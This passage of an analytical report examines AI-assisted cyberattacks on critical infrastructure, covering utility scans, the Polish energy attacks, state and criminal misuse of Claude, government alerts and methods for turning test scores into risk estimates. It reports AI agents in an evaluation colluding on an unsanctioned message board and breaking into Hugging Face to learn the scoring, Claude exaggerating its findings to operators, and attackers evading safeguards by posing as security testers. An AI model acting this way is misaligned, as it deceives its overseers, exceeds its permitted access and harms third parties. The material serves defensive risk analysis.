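Owners also need to know what equipment they have. Fewer than 5% of the organisations in Dragos's work could identify equipment that its maker no longer supports. An owner who doesn't know a machine exists is unlikely to patch it or notice when it behaves oddly.

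### What a scan of water utilities found

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees drinking water, and its internal watchdog has no security product to sell. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) covers a passive scan of 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. Cybersecurity Dive reports the results for less serious weaknesses:

| Result of the scan | Systems | People served |
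|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk weaknesses | 97 | About 26.6 million |
| Medium or low-risk weaknesses | 211 | Almost 83 million |
| Neither | 754 | About 83 million |

About 9% of the systems had serious weaknesses visible from outside, which is plenty for an attacker who doesn't care which system they attack.

The systems with serious weaknesses were larger, serving about 274,000 people each on average, compared with about 111,000 for those where the scan found nothing. The most likely reason is that big utilities have more computers connected to the internet, so there is more for a scan to find. We can't conclude from this that they are easier to attack.

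A passive scan is also a poor substitute for an inspection because it records only what is visible from the internet. It can't show whether a weak web server gives access to the pumps or only to the billing department, what weaknesses exist inside the network, or whether anyone is monitoring it. An intruder who got in by email could still quickly compromise a utility with a clean scan.

The scan left out utilities serving fewer than 50,000 people. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts rural water utilities among the country's most vulnerable infrastructure operators. This is what one would expect of utilities with few staff, but it is a general judgement rather than a measurement.

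Attackers already know about exposed equipment. A group known as CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 industrial controllers between November 2023 and January 2024, at least 34 of them in the American water sector, according to CISA figures quoted in the Dragos slides. Akin's *Iran Conflict Spurs CISA Warning for US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes another federal warning about internet-facing controllers, issued in April 2026. In July, after hacks in Minnesota, CISA was still urging water utilities to take exposed systems offline (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). Some of this equipment was evidently still on the internet after two and a half years of attacks and warnings.

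### Default passwords at Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to cause as much destruction as they could at energy sites across Poland. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, published its findings in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

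The wind and solar farms were almost as poorly defended as an easy cyber range. Their grid connections are usually unstaffed and managed remotely. At every affected farm, the remote-access device was reachable from the internet and didn't require a second login factor. Many of the industrial devices behind it still had their default passwords. CERT Polska adds that companies in the industry commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given attackers access to many sites.

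The attackers disabled controllers, and the farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Some farms in this case used the same kind of computer to display the state of the site, which allows a comparison close to a natural experiment. The attackers got into the computers that still had their default password and damaged them. They also tried the ones where somebody had taken the simple step of changing the password, but failed and left those undamaged.

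The attack was partly automated, though, and CERT Polska noticed that after a failure on one device, it didn't continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network. An AI agent that tries something else after a failure might have done more damage. Changing the password would still have helped, but perhaps not for as long.

Attackers who exploit weak defences aren't necessarily unskilled. In *Launched*, Dragos attributes the attack to a group it also holds responsible for power cuts in Ukraine. If that is right, one of the world's most experienced groups at disrupting infrastructure relied on default passwords because they worked. That would be better evidence than any survey that the targets are poorly defended.

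The large heat plant also had a near miss. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there dating back to March 2025, months before the attack, though it couldn't fully confirm that the earlier and later intruders were the same. They had gained access to powerful accounts and could move freely through the office systems. The owner failed to remove them for most of a year, but when they tried to wipe the plant's computers, security software on the machines detected and blocked the attempt.

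At a smaller heat plant that supplies 50,000 residents, however, attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and homes stayed heated. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. Part of the cause was a weak setting in the plant's communications. CERT Polska surveyed organisations with similar systems and found that the setting was common in Poland.

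### Regulated operators and small utilities

Large power companies and nuclear plants in the United States must follow security rules. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that water utilities have had much looser requirements, and that support for stricter oversight and more funding grew after the attacks of summer 2026.

There is some evidence that mandatory security rules reduce the harm from incidents, though not the number of them. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), sites under such rules reported about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects.

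Regulation may not be the only reason that incidents at regulated sites look milder on average. These sites are often bigger and richer, and might have had better backups and more engineers even without the rules. They may also be more thorough in recording small incidents, which would lower the average severity. Comparing similar sites just above and just below the size at which the rules start to apply would give stronger evidence of regulation's effect.

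There is little published evidence on how well grid and nuclear operators are defended. CISA doesn't name the organisations it tests, and its 2023 and November 2024 advisories don't make clear whether either operator was a power company. The common assumption that grid and nuclear operators are much harder targets is therefore reasonable but largely untested in public.

A large operator won't necessarily notice an attack. The large operator of 2022 had mature defences but noticed nothing in three months, while the water utility of 2026 reacted in two minutes. Defences may vary more between well-run and badly run utilities than between industries.

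The Polish case illustrates one advantage of large grid companies, which typically require wind and solar farms to communicate with them over a restricted kind of connection. This made it harder for an intruder at the farms, the weakest sites, to reach the most important site, the grid company's own network.

### When small failures add up

Badly defended sites are often small, and a small site's failure affects few people. If a rural waterworks stops, its customers lose their water, but the next town usually has separate pumps. The total harm from attacks on many waterworks is therefore roughly the sum of the harm from each.

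That sum can still grow faster than the number of towns, because the towns need the same outside help. Most incidents that Dragos handled in 2025 caused an outage of at least a week, and the longest recovery took about three weeks. Those customers had specialists available. If fifty utilities needed the same few firms in the same week, some would have to wait.

A power grid is different because its sites meet demand together. Losing a few doesn't affect consumers as long as the grid has enough spare capacity, but losing too many at once can cause a blackout. The risk of a blackout depends mostly on whether the failures are independent.

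As an invented example, suppose a grid has 1,000 small generating sites of 20 megawatts each and can tolerate a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts, or 50 sites. If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of disabling each site, 20 sites fail on average, and the chance of losing 50 or more is far below one in a million. Suppose instead that 100 of the sites share one weak setting, and the attacker has a 20% chance of discovering it and disabling them all. The average loss is still 20 sites, but there is a 20% chance of losing 2,000 megawatts, twice what the grid can tolerate.

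Default passwords, reused passwords and common settings create this kind of link between sites. Thirty farms were not enough to threaten the Polish grid that day, but the same weakness at several hundred could threaten it, particularly when demand is high and wind and sun supply much of the electricity. A regulator who looks at each small farm separately would correctly conclude that none matters much on its own, but would miss the combined risk.

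### Old networks that confuse an intruder

Some networks are hard to attack because they are hard to understand, regardless of their defences. They may have grown over decades, with no accurate map and with equipment that few people understand. Ranges are tidier, so an agent that does well on them might get lost in a real plant's network.

CISA's exercise at the operator in the November 2024 advisory is the best evidence for this view. The team was skilled and had months to work, but it knew little about the operator's industrial devices and couldn't find a path to their network. It took over administrators' computers, hoping staff would later connect them to other sensitive networks, and waited several weeks, but as far as it could tell it gained nothing. The team in the 2022 exercise was also skilled and had months, and one of its login attempts failed for reasons it never discovered.

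CISA can't say whether there was no path to the industrial network or the team missed one. If the operator had separated the network properly, the team failed to reach it because of good defence rather than confusion. But AI agents have had similar trouble in tests, both among the decoy machines on the Fudan University ranges and with the unfamiliar controllers Zhou and colleagues used.

Disorder helps the attacker too. The November 2024 team got in through a leftover that the defenders didn't know about. It then stayed undetected for months in an old part of the network, where the machines had no security software to raise an alert. A network that its owner doesn't understand is hard to explore and to defend, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

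Agents may handle the confusion better than people, since much of the work is systematic checking of the kind ARTEMIS did well on a large university network. If an agent's trial and error breaks fragile old equipment, the public may lose the service even though the agent never found what it was looking for.

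## What AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory show

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations before any model had finished one of AISI's ranges. In September 2025, seven months before Claude Mythos Preview finished the AISI range The Last Ones, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

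People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise about two dozen intrusions at once.

In practice the supervision took more effort, because Claude often exaggerated its findings. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False claims matter less on a range, where an automatic check decides whether the agent has succeeded.

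The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Tests with safeguards disabled are therefore somewhat more relevant to real attacks than they may seem, at least when the attackers are good at deceiving a model.

Around the same time, Irregular tried to explain why strong test results had not led to a wave of fully automated break-ins. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, models' success rate on its hard private tasks had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. But they still tended to lose their way in long attacks. In the spying campaign, people and purpose-built software made up for that weakness.

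That explanation was reasonable in 2025, but it soon became outdated. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a long attack, in April.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

One campaign by a well-funded group is weak evidence about ordinary attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies nearly 14,000 observed actions using a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

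Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare. About 69% had it help develop attack tools, usually malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, which is a large part of what The Last Ones tests. A range score would therefore have been a poor guide to what most of these people were doing with AI.

Anthropic also scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. With 832 accounts, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could over-represent attackers who left more of the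 work to the model. Because the score includes potential harm, a higher share of risky accounts doesn't necessarily mean more successful break-ins.

An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This fits RAND's suggestion that an agent can supply much of the skill an amateur lacks. However, Claude itself graded the attackers' skill from their activity, and errors in those grades would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

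The 2025 spying group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used fewer techniques (30) than several low-risk accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. A year later, similar software was widely available.

### The rise since September 2026

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by the British government's NCSC on 24 November, describes the change. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models run stages of an attack and were originally meant for authorised security testing. These programs are cheap to run with open-weight models or with access bought from illegal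 resellers. Attackers reportedly used one to breach the European Commission in October.

A week later, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) disclosed "numerous incidents" at American federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

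The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. CISA likewise says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques.

Attacks can still increase greatly without any new technique, because agents save labour. Suppose a group attacks 100 organisations by hand and gets into 5 of them. If agents let it attack 1,000 at the same success rate, it gets into 50. This suggests attackers may have been short of time as much as expertise, which would help explain why so many weak networks had escaped serious harm.

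The size of the rise is hard to judge because none of these agencies has published a count. CISA would not tell Greig (2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*) how many federal agencies were affected. Some of the attackers would probably have attacked without AI, so AI-assisted attacks could rise faster than attacks overall. Investigators may also have become better at recognising the frameworks. According to Martin, attacks had not risen in step with software patches by 22 September or by early November.

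Even so, alerts from five countries are fairly good evidence that something has changed, although the agencies share information and may partly be repeating one another. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

The NCSC adds that the activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The attacker was also noisy in the tests with AI defenders. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

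### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was one of the most serious AI break-ins of the year, and no human attacker was behind it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

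The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence than any range score that agents can break into a working company's systems without a person directing them, because those systems were not built as a test. But hundreds of agents took part, whereas a range score usually describes one agent working alone. Few criminals could run that many agents from a leading laboratory at once.

### Attempts on industrial networks

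The best-documented attempt to reach an industrial network with AI is the January 2026 intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The unknown attacker also broke into other public bodies that winter. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data.

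The attacker had not set out to reach industrial systems and showed no real knowledge of them. Claude identified the link to the plant within hours of getting into the office network, assessed it as valuable and tried to log in. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

AI therefore seems to have changed what the attacker tried to do. Without Claude's suggestion, an intruder who knew nothing about water systems might have ignored the link and taken only the office data. If this happens often, more intruders will try to enter industrial networks, and some may succeed even if each attempt is no more likely to work than before.

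The single failed intrusion is by itself very weak evidence that such boundaries will hold. It is compatible with a true success rate of up to 97.5%, and newer models are stronger.

In August, American agencies, including the National Security Agency and CISA, warned of more direct attempts, according to *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026). *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes the activity as probing, which is far less than controlling a process. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, writes that an industry coalition that cited CISA's warnings blamed familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices exposed to the internet.

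Office ranges are of little use for judging the risk to an exposed controller, because an attacker who can reach it from the internet doesn't need to get through an office network first. In the closest test, by Zhou and colleagues, agents started with direct access to a controller. They attacked only simulated processes, but the results suggest that AI-assisted disruption is more likely at small sites with exposed controllers than at a well-separated power station.

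As of early December 2026, no publicly reported AI-assisted attack had caused physical disruption. In its analysis of the Mexican intrusion, Dragos wrote that it was not seeing AI-enabled disruption of industrial systems and that some public discussion had exaggerated the danger. Dragos sells industrial monitoring and could have gained from a more alarming conclusion, so its assessment was fairly credible when it was written.

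An unpublished case is still possible. CISA has not described the incidents at critical infrastructure organisations, and they may have affected only office computers. The downtime in Britain could have been anything from a broken website to a stopped production line.

In early November, NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports the same prediction. The forecast will be hard to judge unless the agency specifies what counts as such an attack. If an intrusion into a power company's office network is enough, CISA's announcement suggests that one has probably already happened in the United States.

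### Why known attacks are a biased sample

Publicly reported attacks can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. A failed attack rarely makes the news, and the victim may never notice it. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 20. If half of the successes become public but only 1% of the failures do, the public will hear of about 10 successes and 10 failures, so the success rate will appear to be about 50% instead of 2%.

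Other gaps make AI-assisted attacks look rarer than they are. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not what they do with other companies' models. In the Mexican case, the attacker divided the work between two companies' models, so neither company could see all of it. Investigators learned as much as they did because the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider can see what they do with it.

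The NCSC sees noisy attacks partly because those are the ones defenders notice. A quiet AI agent might go undetected, or investigators might mistake its work for a human's.

Real attacks may also understate what AI models can do, because attackers can choose easy targets. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* describes a ransomware operation that used an AI agent and began with an exposed system whose owner had not installed an available patch. The attackers didn't need to try anything harder. The lack of novel weaknesses in the NCSC's cases doesn't show that the models couldn't have found any, and GPT-6 Astra found several in Irregular's tests.

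### How soon attacks followed the tests

The order of events is not what one would expect if attackers waited for a model to succeed on a range:

| Date | Tests | Real systems |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No model has finished The Last Ones | Anthropic detects the spying campaign |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | | Attacker breaks into Mexican public bodies |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | |
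| July 2026 | Joint assessment reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, finished it once | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | | American agencies warn of AI-assisted probing of controllers |
| September 2026 | | The rise seen by the NCSC begins |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | CISA has responded to numerous incidents |

The two earliest campaigns came before any model finished The Last Ones. A range score measures what an agent can do alone, but real attackers can choose an agent's targets, correct its mistakes and take over when it gets stuck. So a low range score is not good evidence that a model is useless to attackers.

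Widespread use of AI in attacks followed Mythos Preview's success by about five months and Kimi K3's release by less than two. Kimi K3 may have contributed, since the NCSC mentions cheap open models. But many of the attacks were probably much easier than The Last Ones, so older models may have been good enough, and the spread of convenient software may have mattered more than any new model.

The public also learns of attacks late. Anthropic took about two months to disclose the spying campaign, and the NCSC announced the September rise in late November. In the Mexican case, about four months passed between the first intrusions and Gambit's detailed findings. Published cases are therefore usually a few months out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra is too new to appear in them, so the absence of known attacks with it is almost no evidence that none have happened.

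The rise partly supports the early-warning reading. Supporters of that reading expected real attacks to follow the test results within months, and they did. So far, though, the attacks seem mostly to have succeeded against networks that are easy targets, like those in the easy tests. Supporters also expect success against harder targets, but there is little public evidence of that apart from Hugging Face, whose defences are hard to compare with a range's.

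The weak-target reading fits the known attacks best, because attackers are succeeding with old flaws and basic methods. But if many industrial sites are as exposed as Dragos and the NCSC believe, this reading doesn't easily explain why no AI-assisted attack is known to have disrupted one, though attackers may have had too little time.

Supporters of the narrow reading can cite the same lack of disruption and the NCSC's view that good practice would have stopped nearly everything. But few attackers have yet had access to a model that can break into a hardened network. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one that matches GPT-6.2 Astra should appear between March and June 2027. Because attacks are usually disclosed after a delay, the public may not learn how organisations with good defences fare against such models until that summer or autumn.

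## Turning range scores into estimates of risk

A range score is a success rate on one network. The owner of a waterworks wants to know the chance that an attack will stop the water in the next year, which also depends on how many people attack, how often they try, and what they can do once inside. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked its scores to a concrete threat, such as helping a professional hacker compromise critical national infrastructure. Researchers have tried to make this link by extending trends, estimating which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper, and combining scores with expert judgement.

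### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters plot the time horizons of successive models, usually for a 50% success rate, against their release dates and extend the line.

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied this method to hacking. He is a software engineer who did the work as a hobby project. He used 552 tasks, ranging from single commands that take an expert about a second to a puzzle that took the fastest human team 25 hours. For each model he fitted a curve of the form

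*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. The parameter *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *b* equals *θ*, the model succeeds half the time, and the human time for a task of that difficulty is the model's horizon.

The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months. After *m* more months, the trend predicts a horizon of

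6 minutes × 2^(*m*/5)

This gives a predicted horizon of about half an hour for May 2026. That month, AISI reported that a model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, roughly 40 times the predicted horizon.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the two tests. Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per puzzle, while AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. For the hardest puzzles, he also used the fastest competing team's time as the human time, which is shorter than an ordinary expert's would be. The doubling time should be less sensitive to such errors. If every task really took people three times as long as he assumed, every horizon would triple, but the doubling time would stay the same. His doubling time of five months is also close to METR's later estimate of 4.2 months for software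 engineering.

Small differences in doubling time matter in a long forecast. Over two years, the horizon becomes 11 times as long if it doubles every seven months (METR's first estimate for software), 28 times as long if it doubles every five months, and 52 times as long if it doubles every 4.2 months. We can't tell from Peters's data which rate is right for hacking. His trend is based on only seven models, with one attempt per task, and he gave the two oldest a zero on every capture-the-flag puzzle without running them. He estimated most of the human times himself, with help from AI.

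The method's weakest assumption is that human working time captures what makes an attack difficult for a model. Two attacks might each take an expert ten hours, but one could be much harder because a security team is watching. A longer horizon suggests that models will get better at long searches, but it doesn't show whether they will get better at going unnoticed, who will attack, or how much harm the attackers will do.

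### Why a score is not a ceiling

Each point on a trend line reflects a particular agent and the effort put into it, but an attacker can improve the agent before using it. In a 2025 experiment, researchers improved an agent without any outside help, using a small amount of computing equivalent to running one H100, a high-end AI chip, for eight hours. The agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for beginners, rose by more than 40% relative to its starting point. The same relative gain would take an agent from solving half the puzzles to solving more than 70%.

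Hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because the agent can usually tell whether an attempt worked, for example by whether it found the flag, so it can keep only what helped. Criminals also have a financial reason to pay for the extra computing.

The gain might be smaller on a long attack. Beginners' puzzles probably leave more easy improvements to find, and an agent can restart them without limit. A real network may change after a failed attempt, for instance if an account locks or an administrator notices. An attacker could partly avoid this problem by improving the agent on a copy of a range before using it on a real target. A score published before that practice would be too low for the improved agent.

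### Which parts of an attack become cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need a lot of time or rare expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods.

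To choose the basket, they examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and settled on seven types of attack, including phishing and malware. They divided each attack into seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the final goal. They then used incident records and interviews with experts to identify the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most resources from attackers. Finally, they tested a model on tasks that match those bottlenecks.

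If stage *i* costs *c*ᵢ without AI, and AI removes a share *r*ᵢ of that cost, the whole attack costs

*c*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *r*₂) + … + *c*₇(1 − *r*₇)

The amount of work a stage requires therefore matters as much as how well AI performs it. A hypothetical attack on a factory might need 100 days of work: 30 to get in, 10 to take over the office network, and 60 to learn how the plant works and prepare the damage. An agent that does all the office work would save the attacker 10 days, while one that halves the plant work would save 30. In this example, a perfect score on an office range would matter less than moderate skill with industrial equipment.

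In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate varied by skill:

| Skill | Success rate | Challenges that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malware | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11% | 1 of 9 |
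| Exploiting weaknesses | 6% | 1 of 16 |

They judged that such models mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough abilities. That judgement has held up well, as the NCSC and CISA described real AI-assisted attacks in much the same way in late 2026.

The 2025 ranking of skills has not lasted. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's short tasks that test finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on those that test avoiding detection. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that had planned its defences around that ranking would have underestimated how quickly models would learn to exploit flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues expected AI to keep changing attackers' costs and planned to update their results.

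Their method also makes a doubtful inference from a model's success rate to how much effort it saves an attacker. A model that solves 40% of short puzzles in some skill doesn't necessarily remove 40% of an attacker's work at the matching stage. It might remove nearly all of the work if the attacker can retry, or almost none if someone still has to check everything the model does. Their examples include Stuxnet, but none of the seven attack types is specific to industrial equipment, so the results are of little direct use to a power station.

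### Combining scores with expert estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go furthest towards an actual estimate of harm. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. In two of them, a highly capable group moves from the office network of an infrastructure operator to its industrial systems, at a small site in one case and a large site in the other. The basic calculation is

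expected yearly harm = *N* × *A* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* the harm from each success, in dollars. To get *P*, the team divides an attack into steps and requires all of them to succeed.

They first use incident data and expert review to estimate each number for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. Then they ask how the number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 weaknesses from real software. Because the estimators give ranges as well as single figures, a computer can draw values from those ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is.

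In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of the time increased the estimated risk. A model that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks would increase it much further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and publish them mainly so experts can see where they disagree.

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. At least one of the two infrastructure scenarios therefore depends on simulated experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts predicted less risk than the human experts and were more certain, especially for very capable AI. If the same is true of infrastructure, those estimates may understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

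Expert judgement has a good record in some other fields. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. That record may not hold for cyberattacks, because attackers, unlike the pumps in a nuclear plant, might change their behaviour after an estimate is published.

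The weakest assumption is that a score on a puzzle can inform estimates for steps that have little in common with puzzles, such as tricking an employee or crossing into a control network. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked suitable tests for some steps. Tests can also fail to distinguish between models once the models do well on them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on Irregular's short network tasks, so a risk model based on those scores would rate them as almost equally dangerous, although only Astra solved Zero Energy.

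AI-assisted attacks have increased since the forecast, which is consistent with its direction, but its size can't be tested yet because no agency has published a count. The missing count matters because the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause, than about chances of success. A better range would improve the estimate of *P*, but much of the uncertainty is in *N*, *A* and *H*.

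### A worked example

The example below follows one attempt to cause physical harm at an industrial site. All the probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Evidence that could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the office network | 0.3 | 0.3 | Incident records, exercises on live networks |
| Taking over the office network | 0.6 | 0.6 | Office ranges |
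| Staying unseen for long enough | 0.2 | 0.7 | Contests with active defenders |
| Crossing into the industrial network | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tests on sites with a strong boundary |
| Causing a physical effect | 0.1 | 0.3 | Tests on controllers and realistic plants |
| **All five** | **0.1%** | **1.1%** | |

Changing two of the five guesses raises the product about tenfold, from 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.00108 to 0.01134. Both changes are easy to defend. For example, if intruders have a 5% chance of getting caught at each of 32 steps, about 19% stay unseen, but almost all of them would on a network where nobody reads the alerts.

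An easy range helps estimate only the second step. If a new model took over every office network it entered, that step's probability would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the totals would rise to about 0.2% and 1.9%. If an attacker improved an agent by 40%, as in the experiment on beginners' puzzles, the probability would rise to 0.84 and the totals to about 0.15% and 1.6%. These increases matter to an owner, but they are small compared with the uncertainty about defenders and physical effects.

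The risk looks different for a whole country. If attackers make one attempt at each of 100 independent targets, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^100

This is about 10% with the lower estimate and 68% with the higher one. An owner could reasonably consider a 1.1% chance small, but a government would have to expect a successful attack somewhere.

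The targets are not really independent, though, because many sites share suppliers, default passwords or equipment. As with the small generating sites on a power grid, shared weaknesses make it more likely that many targets fail at once. In the extreme case where either all 100 fail or none do, the chance of at least one success falls back to 0.1% or 1.1%, but a success then means losing all 100. Defenders can also create dependence that helps them, for example when the first victim warns the others.

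Not knowing which estimate is right has a similar effect. Suppose the lower and higher estimates are equally plausible, and whichever is right applies to all 100 targets. The chance of at least one success is then the average of 10% and 68%, or 39%. Averaging the two values of *p* first and then assuming independence would give 46%.

Steps within one attack can depend on each other too. An operator that neglects its office network probably also neglects the boundary between that network and its plant. Suppose the chances of taking over the office network and then crossing into the plant are 0.9 and 0.5 at badly run sites, and 0.3 and 0.1 at well-run ones. If half the sites are badly run, the averages are still 0.6 and 0.3, but the average chance of completing both steps is 24%, not the 18% obtained by multiplying those averages. The totals in the table would be a quarter too low.

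The table also covers only one route. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) describes recent attacks in which hackers thawed food in French supermarkets by turning up the temperature of refrigeration units. According to Richard Horne of the NCSC, the equipment was outdated, directly connected to the internet and protected only by default passwords. He said this was not an AI attack. The attackers did not need to take over an office network first, so a calculation that starts with the office network would have missed the risk.

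Adding such a route can change the risk estimate more than any range score. Suppose 2% of sites have a controller that anyone on the internet can reach and use, and an attacker who finds one has a 10% chance of causing a physical effect. The chance of a physical effect by that route is then 0.2% per site, twice the total for the longer route in the lower estimate.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

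AI companies mostly set thresholds instead of calculating risk in this way, so that evidence of a particular ability triggers particular safeguards. OpenAI's highest level is called Critical. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes two ways a model can reach it for hacking. The model can find previously unknown flaws in hardened systems and turn them into working attacks by itself, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

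Both criteria depend on hardened targets, so success on an easy range can't show that a model meets either. A model could finish The Last Ones in every attempt by following the planted route with familiar techniques. Zero Energy is more relevant because it had no planted route and the agents received little more than a goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI believes its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

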